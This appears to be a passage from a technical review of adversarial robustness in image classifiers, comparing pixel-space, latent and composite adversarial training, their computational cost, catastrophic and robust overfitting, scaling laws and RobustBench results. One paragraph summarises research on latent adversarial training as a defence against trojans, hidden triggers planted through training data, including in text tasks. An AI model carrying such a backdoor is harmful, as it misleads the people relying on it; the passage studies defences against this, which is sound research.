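Nominal training is harder to beat on large datasets. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) compares the clean accuracy of five augmentation methods on four datasets. On ImageNet, all five did worse than nominal training, by 0.15 to 15.13 points. StyleAug, which repaints images in random styles, lost the most. It also lost 26.06 points on CIFAR-100 but gained 0.34 on CIFAR-10. DeepAug, which distorts images by passing them through a neural network with altered weights, lost 4.43 points on ImageNet and 15.57 on CIFAR-100.

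Neither method searches a latent space, so these losses don't apply directly to AdvMix or to flows. But they show that visible changes made by a neural network can lower clean accuracy more than pixel-space training did in any of the comparisons above. The largest loss in those comparisons was 19.5 points, with the ℓ2 limit on CIFAR-10.

RandAug, which applies randomly chosen standard operations such as rotations and changes of contrast, raised accuracy by 5.52 points on CIFAR-10 and 9.38 on CIFAR-100 but lowered it by 0.63 on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 gain probably overstates RandAug's benefit. The nominal network scored 90.25% on that dataset, close to what Yüksel and colleagues got with no crops or flips, so any basic augmentation might have produced some of the gain. The loss on ImageNet suggests that gains on small photographs may not carry over to a dataset with over a million large ones.

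Diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise step by step, have since become a common source of extra training images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) starts from an existing adversarial training recipe that uses up to 50 million generated images for CIFAR-10, a thousand times the number of real training images. It adds the diffusion model's internal representations as a further training signal, which raised both clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

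These diffusion images are additional examples of each class rather than semantic variations of particular photographs, so the experiment does not compare diffusion-based semantic augmentation with an ℓ∞-trained network. It does change what a fair baseline would be, because a generator can now improve the clean accuracy of pixel-space networks too. The pixel-space networks that performed worse than latent training in the 2019 and 2021 studies learned only from the original training images.

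## Whether robustness to one kind of variation carries over to another

Accuracy on unmodified photographs does not show how each kind of training affects robustness. Learning to withstand pixel changes might make a network better or worse at handling a change of lighting. Finding out requires cross-tests, in which a network is trained on one kind of variation and tested on another.

Most of the figures come from four studies. In *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness* (2020), Lin, Lau and colleagues trained networks on pixel changes, on latent changes and on both. Yüksel and colleagues, Poursaeed and colleagues, and Tsai and colleagues each attacked their own networks in several ways. Where the table gives two figures, the first is accuracy under attack after nominal training and the second is accuracy after the training named in that row.

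| Trained on | Tested on pixel changes | Tested on latent changes | Tested on colour, light and rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel changes | 0.0% → 38.9% (Lin and colleagues) | 0.3% → 7.2% (Lin and colleagues); 58.8% → 36.2% (Yüksel and colleagues) | 63.5% → 44.4% (Tsai and colleagues) |
| Latent changes | 0.0% → 0.3% (Lin and colleagues); 39.4%, no nominal figure (Poursaeed and colleagues) | 0.3% → 27.5% (Lin and colleagues); 58.8% → 76.4% (Yüksel and colleagues) | 52.3% under recolouring, no nominal figure (Poursaeed and colleagues) |
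| Pixel and latent changes | 0.0% → 37.9% (Lin and colleagues) | 0.3% → 20.5% (Lin and colleagues) | not tested |
| Pixel changes, colour, light and rotation | 0.8% → 49.6% with all of these at once (Tsai and colleagues) | not tested | 53.5% → 70.6% (Tsai and colleagues) |

Training improves robustness to the kind of variation used in training, as expected. The studies' results conflict on whether pixel-space training helps or hurts under latent changes, and on whether latent training gives any protection against pixel attacks.

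### Pixel-trained networks under coarse and fine changes

Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities*, measured separately how networks cope with coarse and fine changes. They used BigGAN, a GAN trained on ImageNet. As in StyleGAN, early layers control coarse features (the shape of a building) and late layers control fine ones (the texture of a brick). Their test works as follows:

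1. Generate an image of a chosen class, and skip it if the classifier gets it wrong.
2. Pick a wrong label at random.
3. Change the activations inside the generator by gradient descent until the classifier gives that label. The limit on the size of the change starts at 1 and grows by 3% plus 0.1 after every step.
4. Ask five people whether the image still shows the original class.

The size of a change counts each activation in units of its usual spread, so that no single neuron dominates. A network that needs a larger change is more robust. The average sizes were:

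| Network | All layers | First six (coarse) | Middle six | Last six (fine) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, nominal | 4.2 | 89 | 4.2 | 7.4 |
| ResNet50, pixel-trained, ℓ2 | 36 | 33 | 21 | 141 |
| ResNet50, pixel-trained, ℓ∞ | 35 | 29 | 22 | 102 |
| EfficientNet, no adversarial training | 36 | 97 | 22 | 24 |

The pixel-trained networks withstood fine changes 14 to 19 times as large as the nominal ResNet50 did, but coarse changes only about a third as large. The abstract's description of pixel-space training as "not just unhelpful" but counterproductive holds only for coarse changes. When the search could use every layer, the pixel-trained networks withstood changes more than eight times as large as the nominal network did. EfficientNet, a more accurate network, matched them in that search without any adversarial training and was the most robust of the four networks to coarse changes.

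Dunn and colleagues suggested that nominal networks rely mainly on texture. Pixel-space training discourages this, so the network relies more on coarse features, some of which may also be only loosely related to the label.

It is less certain that the attack was equally strong against every network. The search over all layers also allows changes to the middle six alone, so the smallest change over all layers can't be larger than the smallest one in the middle layers. Yet for three of the four networks, the search over all layers stopped at about 36, missing the smaller changes of about 22 that the search in the middle layers found.

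One likely reason is that the limit keeps growing even if the search hasn't tried everything within it. The limit reaches 33 after about 72 steps and 89 after about 104. A network that is slow to attack will therefore look robust, and the nominal ResNet50 may have been slower to attack through the early layers. Growing the limit more slowly would test this.

Another possible bias would instead make the pixel-trained networks look more robust. Their ImageNet accuracy was only 55% to 58%, against 76% for the nominal ResNet50. Since the test skips images that a network gets wrong, they were probably tested on easier images. This bias can't explain their weakness to coarse changes.

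On MNIST, pixel-space training improved robustness to fine changes but did not affect robustness to coarse ones. Dunn and colleagues thought the harm did not appear because coarse and fine changes differ too little in small, simple images.

### Latent attacks with opposite results

On CIFAR-10, Yüksel and colleagues found that their adversarial flow variations reduced a nominal network's accuracy to 58.8% and a pixel-trained network's to 36.2%. The pixel-trained network started out less accurate, but it also lost a larger share of its accuracy, 57% against 38%. The largest change to any pixel value averaged 0.44, about 15 times the radius of 0.03 used in pixel-space training, so the pixel-trained network had not been trained on changes of this size.

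The search took only three steps, which may have made it more effective against the pixel-trained network. A short search gets closer to the worst case when the loss varies smoothly, and pixel-space training tends to make the loss smoother. Yüksel and colleagues did not state whether they repeated the search for each network. If they reused images found by attacking the nominal network, the test was hardest on that network, and the pixel-trained network's weakness is even more surprising.

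The test with random latent noise avoids both problems, because the noise doesn't depend on any classifier. The nominal network lost 4.8% of its accuracy and the pixel-trained one lost 9.4%, so the pixel-trained network really was more sensitive to these variations.

Lin and colleagues got the opposite result with a 50-step search through StyleGAN's latent space. The nominal network classified 0.3% of the attacked images correctly, and the pixel-trained one 7.2%. Poursaeed and colleagues report similar figures, 0.0% and 6.3%. But both attacks defeated the nominal network on almost every image, so pixel-space training could hardly have lowered accuracy further. Detecting harm requires an attack weak enough that the nominal network still classifies a fair number of images correctly. Both studies could have checked for harm by reporting accuracy at several attack sizes.

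The type of change may also matter. A search through StyleGAN can alter fine styles, and the results of Dunn and colleagues suggest that pixel-space training helps against such changes. The flow variations changed some pixels by almost half the range from black to white, so they may have been more like coarse changes. Running both attacks on the same networks would show whether this explains the disagreement.

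Even a mathematical guarantee of robustness to pixel perturbations does not extend to latent changes. Poursaeed and colleagues tested a network protected by randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. This guarantees a minimum accuracy under all perturbations up to some ℓ2 radius. The network's accuracy was 63.1% on clean images, 37.8% after changes to StyleGAN's fine-detail noise inputs, and 21.7% after changes to its styles. The altered images lie outside the ℓ2 ball, so the guarantee does not cover them.

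### Latent-trained networks under other attacks

Imperfect decoders complicate most studies of latent training. Lin and colleagues avoided this by building a dataset that a generator can reproduce exactly. They trained StyleGAN on 69,480 photographs from ten broad ImageNet categories, searched for each photograph's latent code, and replaced the photograph with the decoded image. They replaced 7,200 test photographs in the same way, so every image in the dataset is on the generator's manifold.

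They then trained ResNet-50 networks with a pixel radius of 4/255 or a latent radius of 0.02. The searches took five steps in training and 50 in testing:

| Training | Unmodified images | Pixel attack | Latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Pixel changes | 73.3% | 38.9% | 7.2% |
| Latent changes | 78.1% | 0.3% | 27.5% |
| Both | 78.0% | 37.9% | 20.5% |

Latent training gave almost no protection against the pixel attack. Lin and colleagues attributed this to training the network without off-manifold images, such as those with added speckle.

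In Poursaeed and colleagues' experiment on LSUN scenes, by contrast, the latent-trained network kept 39.4% accuracy under PGD. They also tested three other attacks: a spatial attack, which moves pixels slightly; a recolouring attack, which changes the image's colours; and a perceptual attack, which searches among images whose internal features in a neural network are close to those of the original.

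| Training | Latent | PGD | Spatial | Recolouring | Perceptual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent changes | 78.4% | 39.4% | 47.8% | 52.3% | 28.9% |
| PGD on pixels | 6.3% | 56.7% | 5.1% | 37.9% | 2.8% |
| Spatial changes | 5.4% | 3.1% | 66.0% | 4.1% | 2.2% |
| Recolouring | 4.7% | 7.3% | 0.4% | 60.7% | 1.7% |
| Perceptual changes | 18.3% | 40.1% | 46.3% | 42.5% | 30.1% |

Training on spatial changes or recolouring gave hardly any protection against other attacks. Pixel-space training carried over only to recolouring, perhaps because slight changes of colour fit inside the ℓ∞ ball. Training on latent changes gave an average accuracy of 42.1% across the four attacks left out of training, compared with about 37% for perceptual training and 13.0% for PGD training.

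Poursaeed and colleagues also reported an average accuracy of 22.7% for AdvProp, the method with separate batch normalisation layers. That average includes accuracy under PGD, the attack used to train AdvProp. Without PGD, the average is about 14%, similar to that of ordinary PGD training.

The 39.4% under PGD is hard to reconcile with the 0.3% of Lin and colleagues. Poursaeed and colleagues also trained on changes to StyleGAN's noise inputs, which produce faint detail that people barely notice, and this detail may be close enough to pixel noise to help. Alternatively, their attack may have been weak, since they stated neither a radius nor a number of steps for PGD and did not use AutoAttack. Repeating the training without the noise changes, and testing both versions with AutoAttack, would separate the two explanations. Until then, 39.4% is best read as an upper limit, because the strength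 of the attack is unknown.

### Training on pixel and latent changes together

Since each kind of training seemed to leave a gap that the other filled, Lin and colleagues combined them in dual manifold adversarial training:

min over θ of E [ max over δ of L(θ, g(w) + δ, y) + max over λ of L(θ, g(w + λ), y) ]

Here g is the generator and w is the code of the training image. The first search changes the pixels of the decoded image by δ, and the second changes its code by λ. Each update runs both searches against the current weights and lowers the sum of the two losses.

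Combining pixel-space and latent training gave nearly the same robustness to pixel attacks as pixel-space training alone (37.9% against 38.9%). Under the latent attack, the combination scored seven points lower than latent training alone but 13 points higher than pixel-space training alone.

It also helped against attacks that no network had trained on:

| Attack | Nominal | Pixel-trained | Latent-trained | Both |
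|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.0% | 19.8% | 22.4% | 31.8% |
| Snow | 0.1% | 46.4% | 28.4% | 51.2% |
| Elastic distortion | 1.2% | 50.3% | 48.7% | 56.1% |
| Gabor (striped noise) | 0.0% | 50.4% | 5.2% | 51.6% |
| JPEG compression | 0.0% | 10.2% | 0.5% | 14.3% |
| ℓ2 | 1.7% | 42.0% | 5.9% | 51.4% |
| ℓ1 | 0.0% | 21.2% | 14.7% | 29.7% |

Dual training had the highest accuracy under all seven attacks, averaging 40.9%, compared with 34.3% for pixel-space training and 18.0% for latent training. Latent training beat pixel-space training only on fog, which changes large areas of the image together.

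Dual training uses two adversarial images for every original, so part of its lead could come from the extra training. A fair control would also use two in pixel-space training, perhaps with a different radius or norm for the second.

The advantage was also less consistent with TRADES. Adding a latent term to TRADES raised accuracy under the latent attack from 8.9% to 26.8% but lowered it under the pixel attack from 46.1% to 42.6%. The extra term improved accuracy against four of the six unseen attacks in that experiment and lowered it by about one point against the other two, snow and Gabor noise.

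To check whether the benefit depended on the artificial dataset, Lin and colleagues tested the same networks on the original photographs. Dual training was again slightly behind pixel-space training under the pixel attack, at 34.6% against 37.3%. It was ahead by 4 to 13 points on fog, snow, elastic distortion, JPEG and ℓ2, and slightly behind on Gabor noise. The published ℓ1 results for the photographs match those for the decoded images to the second decimal for all four adversarially trained networks, which suggests a copying error, so they can't be relied on.

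### Combining changes of colour, light and rotation

The composite attack of Tsai and colleagues needs no generator. Besides rotating the image slightly, it can shift the hue to any point on the colour wheel, multiply saturation and contrast by 0.7 to 1.3, and shift brightness by up to 0.2. The full version adds the ℓ∞ perturbation. With the changes applied in random order, CIFAR-10 accuracy was:

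| Network | Training | Clean | Colour, light and rotation | The same plus ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Nominal | 95.2% | 63.5% | 1.1% |
| ResNet50 | PGD | 87.0% | 44.4% | 26.0% |
| WideResNet34 | Nominal | 94.0% | 53.5% | 0.8% |
| WideResNet34 | TRADES | 84.9% | 37.2% | 13.4% |
| WideResNet34 | Composite, from scratch | 84.6% | 70.6% | 49.6% |
| WideResNet34 | Composite, starting from TRADES | 84.7% | 72.7% | 53.2% |

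Pixel-space training lowered accuracy under changes of colour, light and rotation by 19 points for one architecture and 16 for the other. About half of each drop was also present on clean images. The rest is a loss of robustness, because the nominal networks kept 67% and 57% of their clean accuracy under these changes, while the pixel-trained networks kept only 51% and 44%. This agrees with the result of Yüksel and colleagues, although the two studies used very different variations.

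The ranking reversed when the attack also included an ℓ∞ perturbation, because the nominal networks have almost no defence against one. Which network is more robust therefore depends on whether the test includes any pixel attack.

Composite training did best in both tests, but it included all six kinds of change used in the attack. The results therefore show that one network can learn to resist several kinds of change at once, not that its robustness extends to new kinds.

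The order of the changes matters too. When the attack also searched for the most damaging order, accuracy under colour, light and rotation fell from 37.2% to 11.5% for the TRADES network and from 72.7% to 64.0% for the better composite network. Testing with a random order therefore overstated every network's robustness, especially that of the TRADES network.

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2019), Engstrom, Tran and colleagues found that pixel-space adversarial training gives little protection against rotations and shifts. They also found that gradient steps don't reliably find the worst rotation or shift. Trying a grid of values is more dependable, and it is practical because an attacker has so few parameters to choose. Composite attacks that rotate images by gradient steps may therefore be weaker than they look.

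### Blur, noise and weather without an attacker

Lin and colleagues use fog and snow as attacks, searching for the pattern that harms the classifier most. Benchmarks of common corruptions apply blur, noise, fog or snow without regard to the classifier. The two kinds of test can give opposite results for the same type of change.

Pixel-space training raised accuracy under adversarial fog from almost zero to 19.8%. Yet Dunn and colleagues cite earlier work by Yin and colleagues in which networks trained against pixel attacks were less robust to artificial fog that was not chosen adversarially. These results can both be true, because a normally trained network may classify most foggy images correctly and still fail when an attacker searches for fog that fools it. Pixel-space training makes that search harder, but it also makes the network rely more on smooth, large-scale patterns, which fog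 disturbs.

Robustness to common corruptions depends heavily on ε. In 2021, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion reported in *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* that pixel-space adversarial training is a strong baseline when ε is chosen for this purpose. The suitable ε is smaller than those usually used to resist attacks.

A small ε can help because accuracy on corrupted images depends on both clean accuracy and the drop caused by the corruption. As an invented example, suppose a nominal network scores 95% on clean images and 75% on corrupted ones, a drop of 20 points. Training with a large ε might halve the drop but lower clean accuracy to 84%, which leaves 74% on corrupted images. With a small ε, clean accuracy might be 94% and the drop 14 points, which leaves 80%. A small ε is therefore most useful when it stops the network from relying on faint patterns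 without lowering clean accuracy much, and when the corruption mainly disturbs such patterns, as noise does. It helps less against fog or a change of contrast.

Cross-tests with a single network adversarially trained in pixel space at a radius of 8/255 can't show that pixel-space training in general makes networks less robust to natural changes.

### Perturbing the classifier's own activations

The term "latent adversarial training" also has a second meaning, in which the perturbation applies to the hidden activations of the classifier instead of the code of a generator. Split the classifier into an early part f₁, which turns the image into activations, and a late part f₂, which turns these into scores. Training then minimises

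E [ max over δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f₂(f₁(x) + δ), y) ]

Suppose there are two labels and the perturbation applies just before the final layer, where the score is 3a + 4b for activations a and b. With an ℓ2 limit of 0.1, the attacker can move the score by at most 0.1 × √(3² + 4²) = 0.5. Earlier layers have no such formula, so the attacker searches with PGD.

This method requires no generative model, and its perturbations can alter any feature the classifier has learned, including large-scale ones that a small pixel change can't alter. But a perturbed set of activations may not correspond to any image, so nobody can check by eye that the label is still correct. As with AdvMix's style numbers, the radius has no fixed meaning, because a network can rescale its activations without changing its predictions. Normalising the activations can prevent this.

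In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024), Casper, Schulze and colleagues compared perturbing a network's activations during training with ordinary adversarial training, which perturbs its inputs. They tested image classifiers against types of attack not used in training and against trojans, which are hidden triggers planted through the training data. Across their image and text tasks, perturbing activations usually gave both better robustness to new attacks and better performance on clean data. The comparison doesn't show whether it would also beat methods such as AdvMix, which train on images from a generator.

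## What adversarial training costs in computation and accuracy

Each time adversarial training uses an image, it searches for a perturbation of that image that raises the model's loss, and this search takes up most of the computation. Early versions also lost considerable accuracy on clean images. Pixel-space training has since recovered much of that accuracy on CIFAR-10, but only with far more computation and training images.

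### Counting passes through the network

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) measures how much computation one training iteration takes for TRADES with ten PGD steps, a common recipe on CIFAR-10. The unit is a forward pass, the computation that turns an image into scores.

Nominal training takes one forward pass and one backward pass, which computes the gradients. The backward pass costs about as much as two forward passes, because it computes gradients both for the weights and for the values passed between layers. An ordinary iteration therefore costs about three forward passes. A TRADES iteration costs 27:

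| Part of the iteration | Cost in forward passes |
|---|---|
| Scores for the clean image, which the attack needs | 1 |
| Ten PGD steps, each with a forward and a backward pass | 20 |
| Scores for the clean and the perturbed image, for the loss | 2 |
| Backward pass for the loss | 4 |
| Total | 27 |

Each backward pass during the attack takes only as much computation as one forward pass, because the attack doesn't need gradients for the weights. The last backward pass takes as much as four, because the loss depends on two images. An adversarial training step takes the equivalent of 27 forward passes and a standard step takes 3, which gives the factor of nine. Bartoldson and colleagues also measured the total with software that counts arithmetic operations, and noted that reusing the clean image's scores from the attack would save one pass.

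With K attack steps, TRADES requires as much computation as 2K + 7 forward passes. The original method of Mądry and colleagues requires 2K + 3, since it uses only the perturbed image. With seven steps, the original method requires 17 passes, or 5.7 times as much computation as nominal training.

Actual training times can be longer than this count suggests. In *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations*, Goodwin, Brown and Helus (2020) trained a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10 against ℓ2 attacks, using two graphics processors. Nominal training took 1.2 hours and seven-step PGD training 9.1 hours, which is 7.4 times as long when calculated from the unrounded times. On Restricted ImageNet, whose images are much larger, the times were 17.7 and 127.5 hours. Part of the excess probably comes from testing the network under attack every five epochs. Some attack software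 also computes gradients for the weights and then discards them, which would raise the count to eight times nominal training.

### Cheaper searches

The obvious way to save computation is to take fewer steps. Goodwin and colleagues describe two methods that do this.

"Free" adversarial training computes the gradients for the weights and the pixels in a single backward pass and updates both at once. It trains on the same batch several times in a row, so the perturbation can improve with each repetition, and starts the next batch from the perturbations left over from the last one. If it uses each batch eight times, it needs only an eighth as many epochs, so the total computation is about the same as for nominal training.

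"Fast" adversarial training is PGD training with a single step from a random point in the ball. The one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues starts at the original image and moves every pixel by ε, so it always ends at a corner of the ball. With a random start, a pixel can begin at −0.5ε and a step of ε then takes it to 0.5ε, so the training images also come from inside the ball. One iteration takes as much computation as five forward passes, or 1.7 times as much as nominal training. In the CIFAR-10 tests of Goodwin and colleagues, which adapted the method to the ℓ2 norm, one-step training took 2.3 times as long as nominal training.

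Fast training can be nearly as good as PGD training at ε = 8/255. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports a RobustBench score of 43.21% for a network from the work that introduced the method. The network of Mądry and colleagues scored 44.0% under AutoAttack, though the two networks differ in more than the number of attack steps. Goodwin and colleagues found that, under ℓ2 attacks, their one-step networks were more accurate than their seven-step ones for small perturbations and less accurate for large ones.

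### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training can also fail through catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under multi-step attacks drops to almost zero within a short stretch of training while accuracy under the one-step attack stays high. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained with a one-step attack in 2017 had overfitted in this way.

A one-step attack assumes that the loss rises in a straight line, so it can miss a peak inside the ball. Suppose the loss is 0.2 at the original image, 3 halfway to the edge of the ball, and 0.1 at the edge. The attack follows the initial slope to the edge and returns an image with low loss. Training on that image doesn't lower the peak. PGD recomputes the gradient after every small step, so it stops near the peak. Starting the one-step attack from a random point makes it harder for the network to learn to resist only one particular endpoint,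 but the attack still assumes that the loss is linear.

The assumption is less reliable at larger ε. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports results consistent with this for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, with the same radius in training and testing. N-FGSM is a one-step method that adds random noise before the step, and AAER is the remedy the work proposes for catastrophic overfitting.

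| Training method | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 22.68% | 14.57% | 10.30% | 0.00% |
| N-FGSM with AAER | 22.93% | 14.73% | 10.35% | 3.46% |
| PGD, ten steps | 23.78% | 15.61% | 10.93% | 4.13% |

At 8/255, the one-step method was only 1.1 points less accurate than ten-step PGD. By the count above, it needs five forward passes per iteration, compared with 23 for PGD. At 32/255, the one-step method lost all its robustness. AAER prevented this, but no method was useful at that radius, since even PGD training reached only 4% accuracy.

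One-step training is therefore a reasonable way to try many more settings of the pixel-space baseline for a comparison at 4/255 or 8/255. It needs regular checks with PGD, because the one-step attack would not reveal a collapse in robustness.

### Robust overfitting and synthetic images

PGD training has a slower problem, called robust overfitting. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* describes how accuracy under attack on test images gets worse as training goes on, although the training loss keeps falling and clean accuracy stays stable. The network learns to resist perturbations of its training images, but this resistance does not carry over to new images. Goodwin and colleagues may have seen the same problem, since their seven-step CIFAR-10 run took 9.1 hours but the network was most accurate under attack after 6.4 hours.

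Stopping training early limits overfitting, but adding images helps more. Over 200 epochs on 50,000 images, the network trains on each image 200 times. With a million extra images and 400 epochs of the same length, it trains on each extra image at most about 20 times, so it is far less likely to memorise it.

The extra images now usually come from a diffusion model. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* lists these CIFAR-10 results for networks without its own addition:

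| Synthetic images | Network | Epochs | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | WideResNet-34-10 | 200 | 84.62% | 55.27% |
| 1 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 400 | 91.12% | 63.35% |
| 1 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 800 | 91.43% | 63.96% |
| 20 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 2,400 | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| 50 million | WideResNet-70-16 | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The first number in a WideResNet's name is its depth in layers, and the second is how many times wider it is than a standard network. Adding a million synthetic images raised accuracy under attack by about eight points, even with a shallower network. With those images, doubling the length of training helped slightly instead of hurting. Part of the gain in the last row comes from a much larger network.

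The first million synthetic images also raised clean accuracy, by 6.5 points. This matters for the comparison with latent training because part of the accuracy that pixel-space baselines lost in the studies of 2019 to 2021 was evidently due to having too few training images, rather than an unavoidable effect of training on pixel noise.

It is less clear why the images help so much, because the diffusion model learned only from the original CIFAR-10 photographs. Bartoldson and colleagues found that more realistic images lower the loss, and one view is that realism matters most. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* suggests that realism might not be the main reason. It cites a finding that diffusion images are easier to classify than real ones, and reports that training on them makes the network encode the information needed for classification in fewer dimensions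 of its final layer.

### How far can more computation go?

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether CIFAR-10 robustness was still low simply because networks and datasets were too small. They trained eight WideResNets with between 6 and 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million synthetic images from generators of different quality. They then fitted a formula for the loss on test images, using TRADES loss under a 40-step PGD attack:

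L = 6.69 / N^0.24 + B / D^0.23 + E

N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The first term is the loss from having a network of limited size, the second is the loss from having limited data, and E is the loss that remains however large both become. Two of the values depend on image quality:

B = 9.89 · (1 + FID)^(−0.28)
E = 0.48 · (1 + FID)^0.16

FID, the Fréchet inception distance, measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones. It is 0 for a perfect match, and their best generator had an FID of 1.65. A second fitted line converts the loss to accuracy under attack:

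accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 · L

Their largest run can serve as a test. It trained a network with 366 million weights on 500 million synthetic images, of which 300 million were unique. With an FID of 1.65, the formula gives

L = 0.059 + 0.075 + 0.561 = 0.695

and an accuracy of about 73.7%. The network actually scored 73.71% under AutoAttack, with a clean accuracy of 93.68%. The agreement is slightly less exact than it looks, because the formula predicts accuracy under PGD, which is usually about one point higher than under AutoAttack. Still, the run used five times as many images as any dataset in the main fit, so this was a real prediction.

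By far the largest term is E. With unlimited weights and unlimited images from the best generator, the loss would still be 0.561, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 84%. Only with perfect images, at an FID of 0, does the limit rise to 90%, the plateau that Bartoldson and colleagues report. (Their small human study put people near 90% on the same task.)

The other two terms shrink slowly as the network and training set grow. Halving the first takes about 18 times as many weights, and halving the second takes about 20 times as many images. Computation grows with the number of weights times the number of images, so halving both terms takes more than 350 times as much computation. For the largest network, halving both would add about five points of accuracy.

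That run took over 10^21 arithmetic operations. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated the number as 7,822 · N · D, compared with 6 · N · D for an ordinary language model. The attack accounts for a factor of nine. Most of the rest comes from a convolutional network applying each weight at many positions in an image. They estimated that, even with unlimited perfect data, matching human performance would take about 10^30 operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics processors.

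The 90% limit is less certain than the prediction for the largest run because it depends on extending both fitted curves far beyond the data, which come from networks with accuracies in the low seventies at best. A second formula, which fits the poorest synthetic data better, has a final loss of 0.52 instead of 0.48, giving a limit of about 87% on the same conversion line. Both formulas describe one recipe and one family of networks, so they do not account for better training methods. It is safer to conclude that, with this recipe, scale alone will not get close to 90% with any practical amount of computation.

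Some of the improvement also came from better matching network size to the amount of data, since earlier researchers had used networks too large for theirs. With the same computation as the previous record of 70.69%, a network with less than a third as many weights reached 71.59% by training on more images. The formula also predicts that using half the optimal number of weights requires only about 10% more computation for training, and the smaller network then takes less computation to run.

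Larger models and datasets also seem to help against visible changes, even without adversarial training. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 vision models under changes such as masks and style shifts. A tenfold increase in training data was associated with a 3.2-point drop in the attack success rate.

### The best results on CIFAR-10

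*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists a model with 75.28% robust accuracy as the most robust on RobustBench at ε = 8/255. The model is a WideResNet-94-16, the design Bartoldson and colleagues used for their largest run, with MeanSparse added, a method that modifies a network's internal features after training. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) instead ranks the network of Bartoldson and colleagues first. The two models' robust accuracies differ by only about 1.5 percentage points. According to Bunzel, the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, so the leaderboard may be missing better recent results.

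| Network | Year | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 2017 | 87.3% | 44.0% |
| TRADES | 2019 | 84.9% | 53.1% |
| WideResNet-70-16, 50 million synthetic images | 2023 | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 300 million synthetic images | 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| WideResNet-94-16 with MeanSparse | 2024 | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| Vision transformer with diffusion features, 50 million synthetic images | 2026 | 95.1% | 72.0% |

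The last row comes from *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, which uses a diffusion model's internal features as an extra training signal. This raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 71.31% to 72.03% and clean accuracy from 94.35% to 95.13%, and it made training only about 4% slower in the CIFAR experiments. The gains were larger without synthetic images, at 2.4 points under attack and 4.6 points on clean images, so the benefits of using a diffusion model for features and for synthetic images partly overlap. On ImageNet at ε = 4/255, the extra signal raised accuracy under attack from 54.34% to 56.42% for one network and from 54.88% to 55.53% for another.

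This network is the most accurate of the six on clean images, though not the most robust. It used a sixth as many unique synthetic images as Bartoldson and colleagues' largest run. Training still takes almost three days on four H100 graphics processors, with 2,000 epochs at about two minutes each.

### How much clean accuracy does it lose?

Papers on adversarial training usually give a network's clean accuracy but not the accuracy the same network would reach with nominal training. Bunzel added the nominal accuracy for 186 RobustBench models published between 2018 and 2024. He matched each robust model to a nominal one of the same design, taking the nominal accuracies from published papers and collections of trained networks.

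For many designs, no such accuracy exists. Nobody seems to have published the nominal accuracy of WideResNet-70-16 on CIFAR-10, for example, so Bunzel used the 95.34% of the smaller WideResNet-40-8 instead. He calls this a proxy match. Of the 184 models he could match, 94 have only a proxy. The table gives the mean loss in clean accuracy, in percentage points:

| Dataset and attack | Models | Loss, all matches | Loss, exact matches only | Exact matches |
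|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 7.59 | 7.92 | 41 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 3.50 | 4.04 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 17.47 | 13.96 | 10 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 8.52 | 8.52 | 30 |

These values come from the paper's tables, which some of its figure captions contradict. According to one caption, no robust CIFAR-10 model exceeds 64% clean accuracy, but the mean in the tables is 87.49%.

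The CIFAR-100 figure of 17.47 points is probably too high. The most robust model on that dataset is a WideResNet-70-16 with 75.13% clean accuracy, which Bunzel puts 20.21 points below its proxy. The proxy's accuracy must then be 95.34%, which is the accuracy of WideResNet-40-8 on CIFAR-10, not CIFAR-100. A similar network, WideResNet-28-10, has a nominal accuracy of only 80.75% on CIFAR-100, which would make the loss 5.6 points. Other CIFAR-100 proxies may contain the same error, since the largest loss falls from 34.48 to 21.52 points when only exact matches count. The exact-match mean of 13.96 points is safer, though it is based on only ten models.

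On CIFAR-10, the proxies may instead understate the loss of accuracy slightly, because a larger network trained normally would probably do better than its smaller stand-in. On ImageNet, Bunzel used older versions of some networks as baselines instead of versions with an improved training recipe. Better baselines would increase the measured loss.

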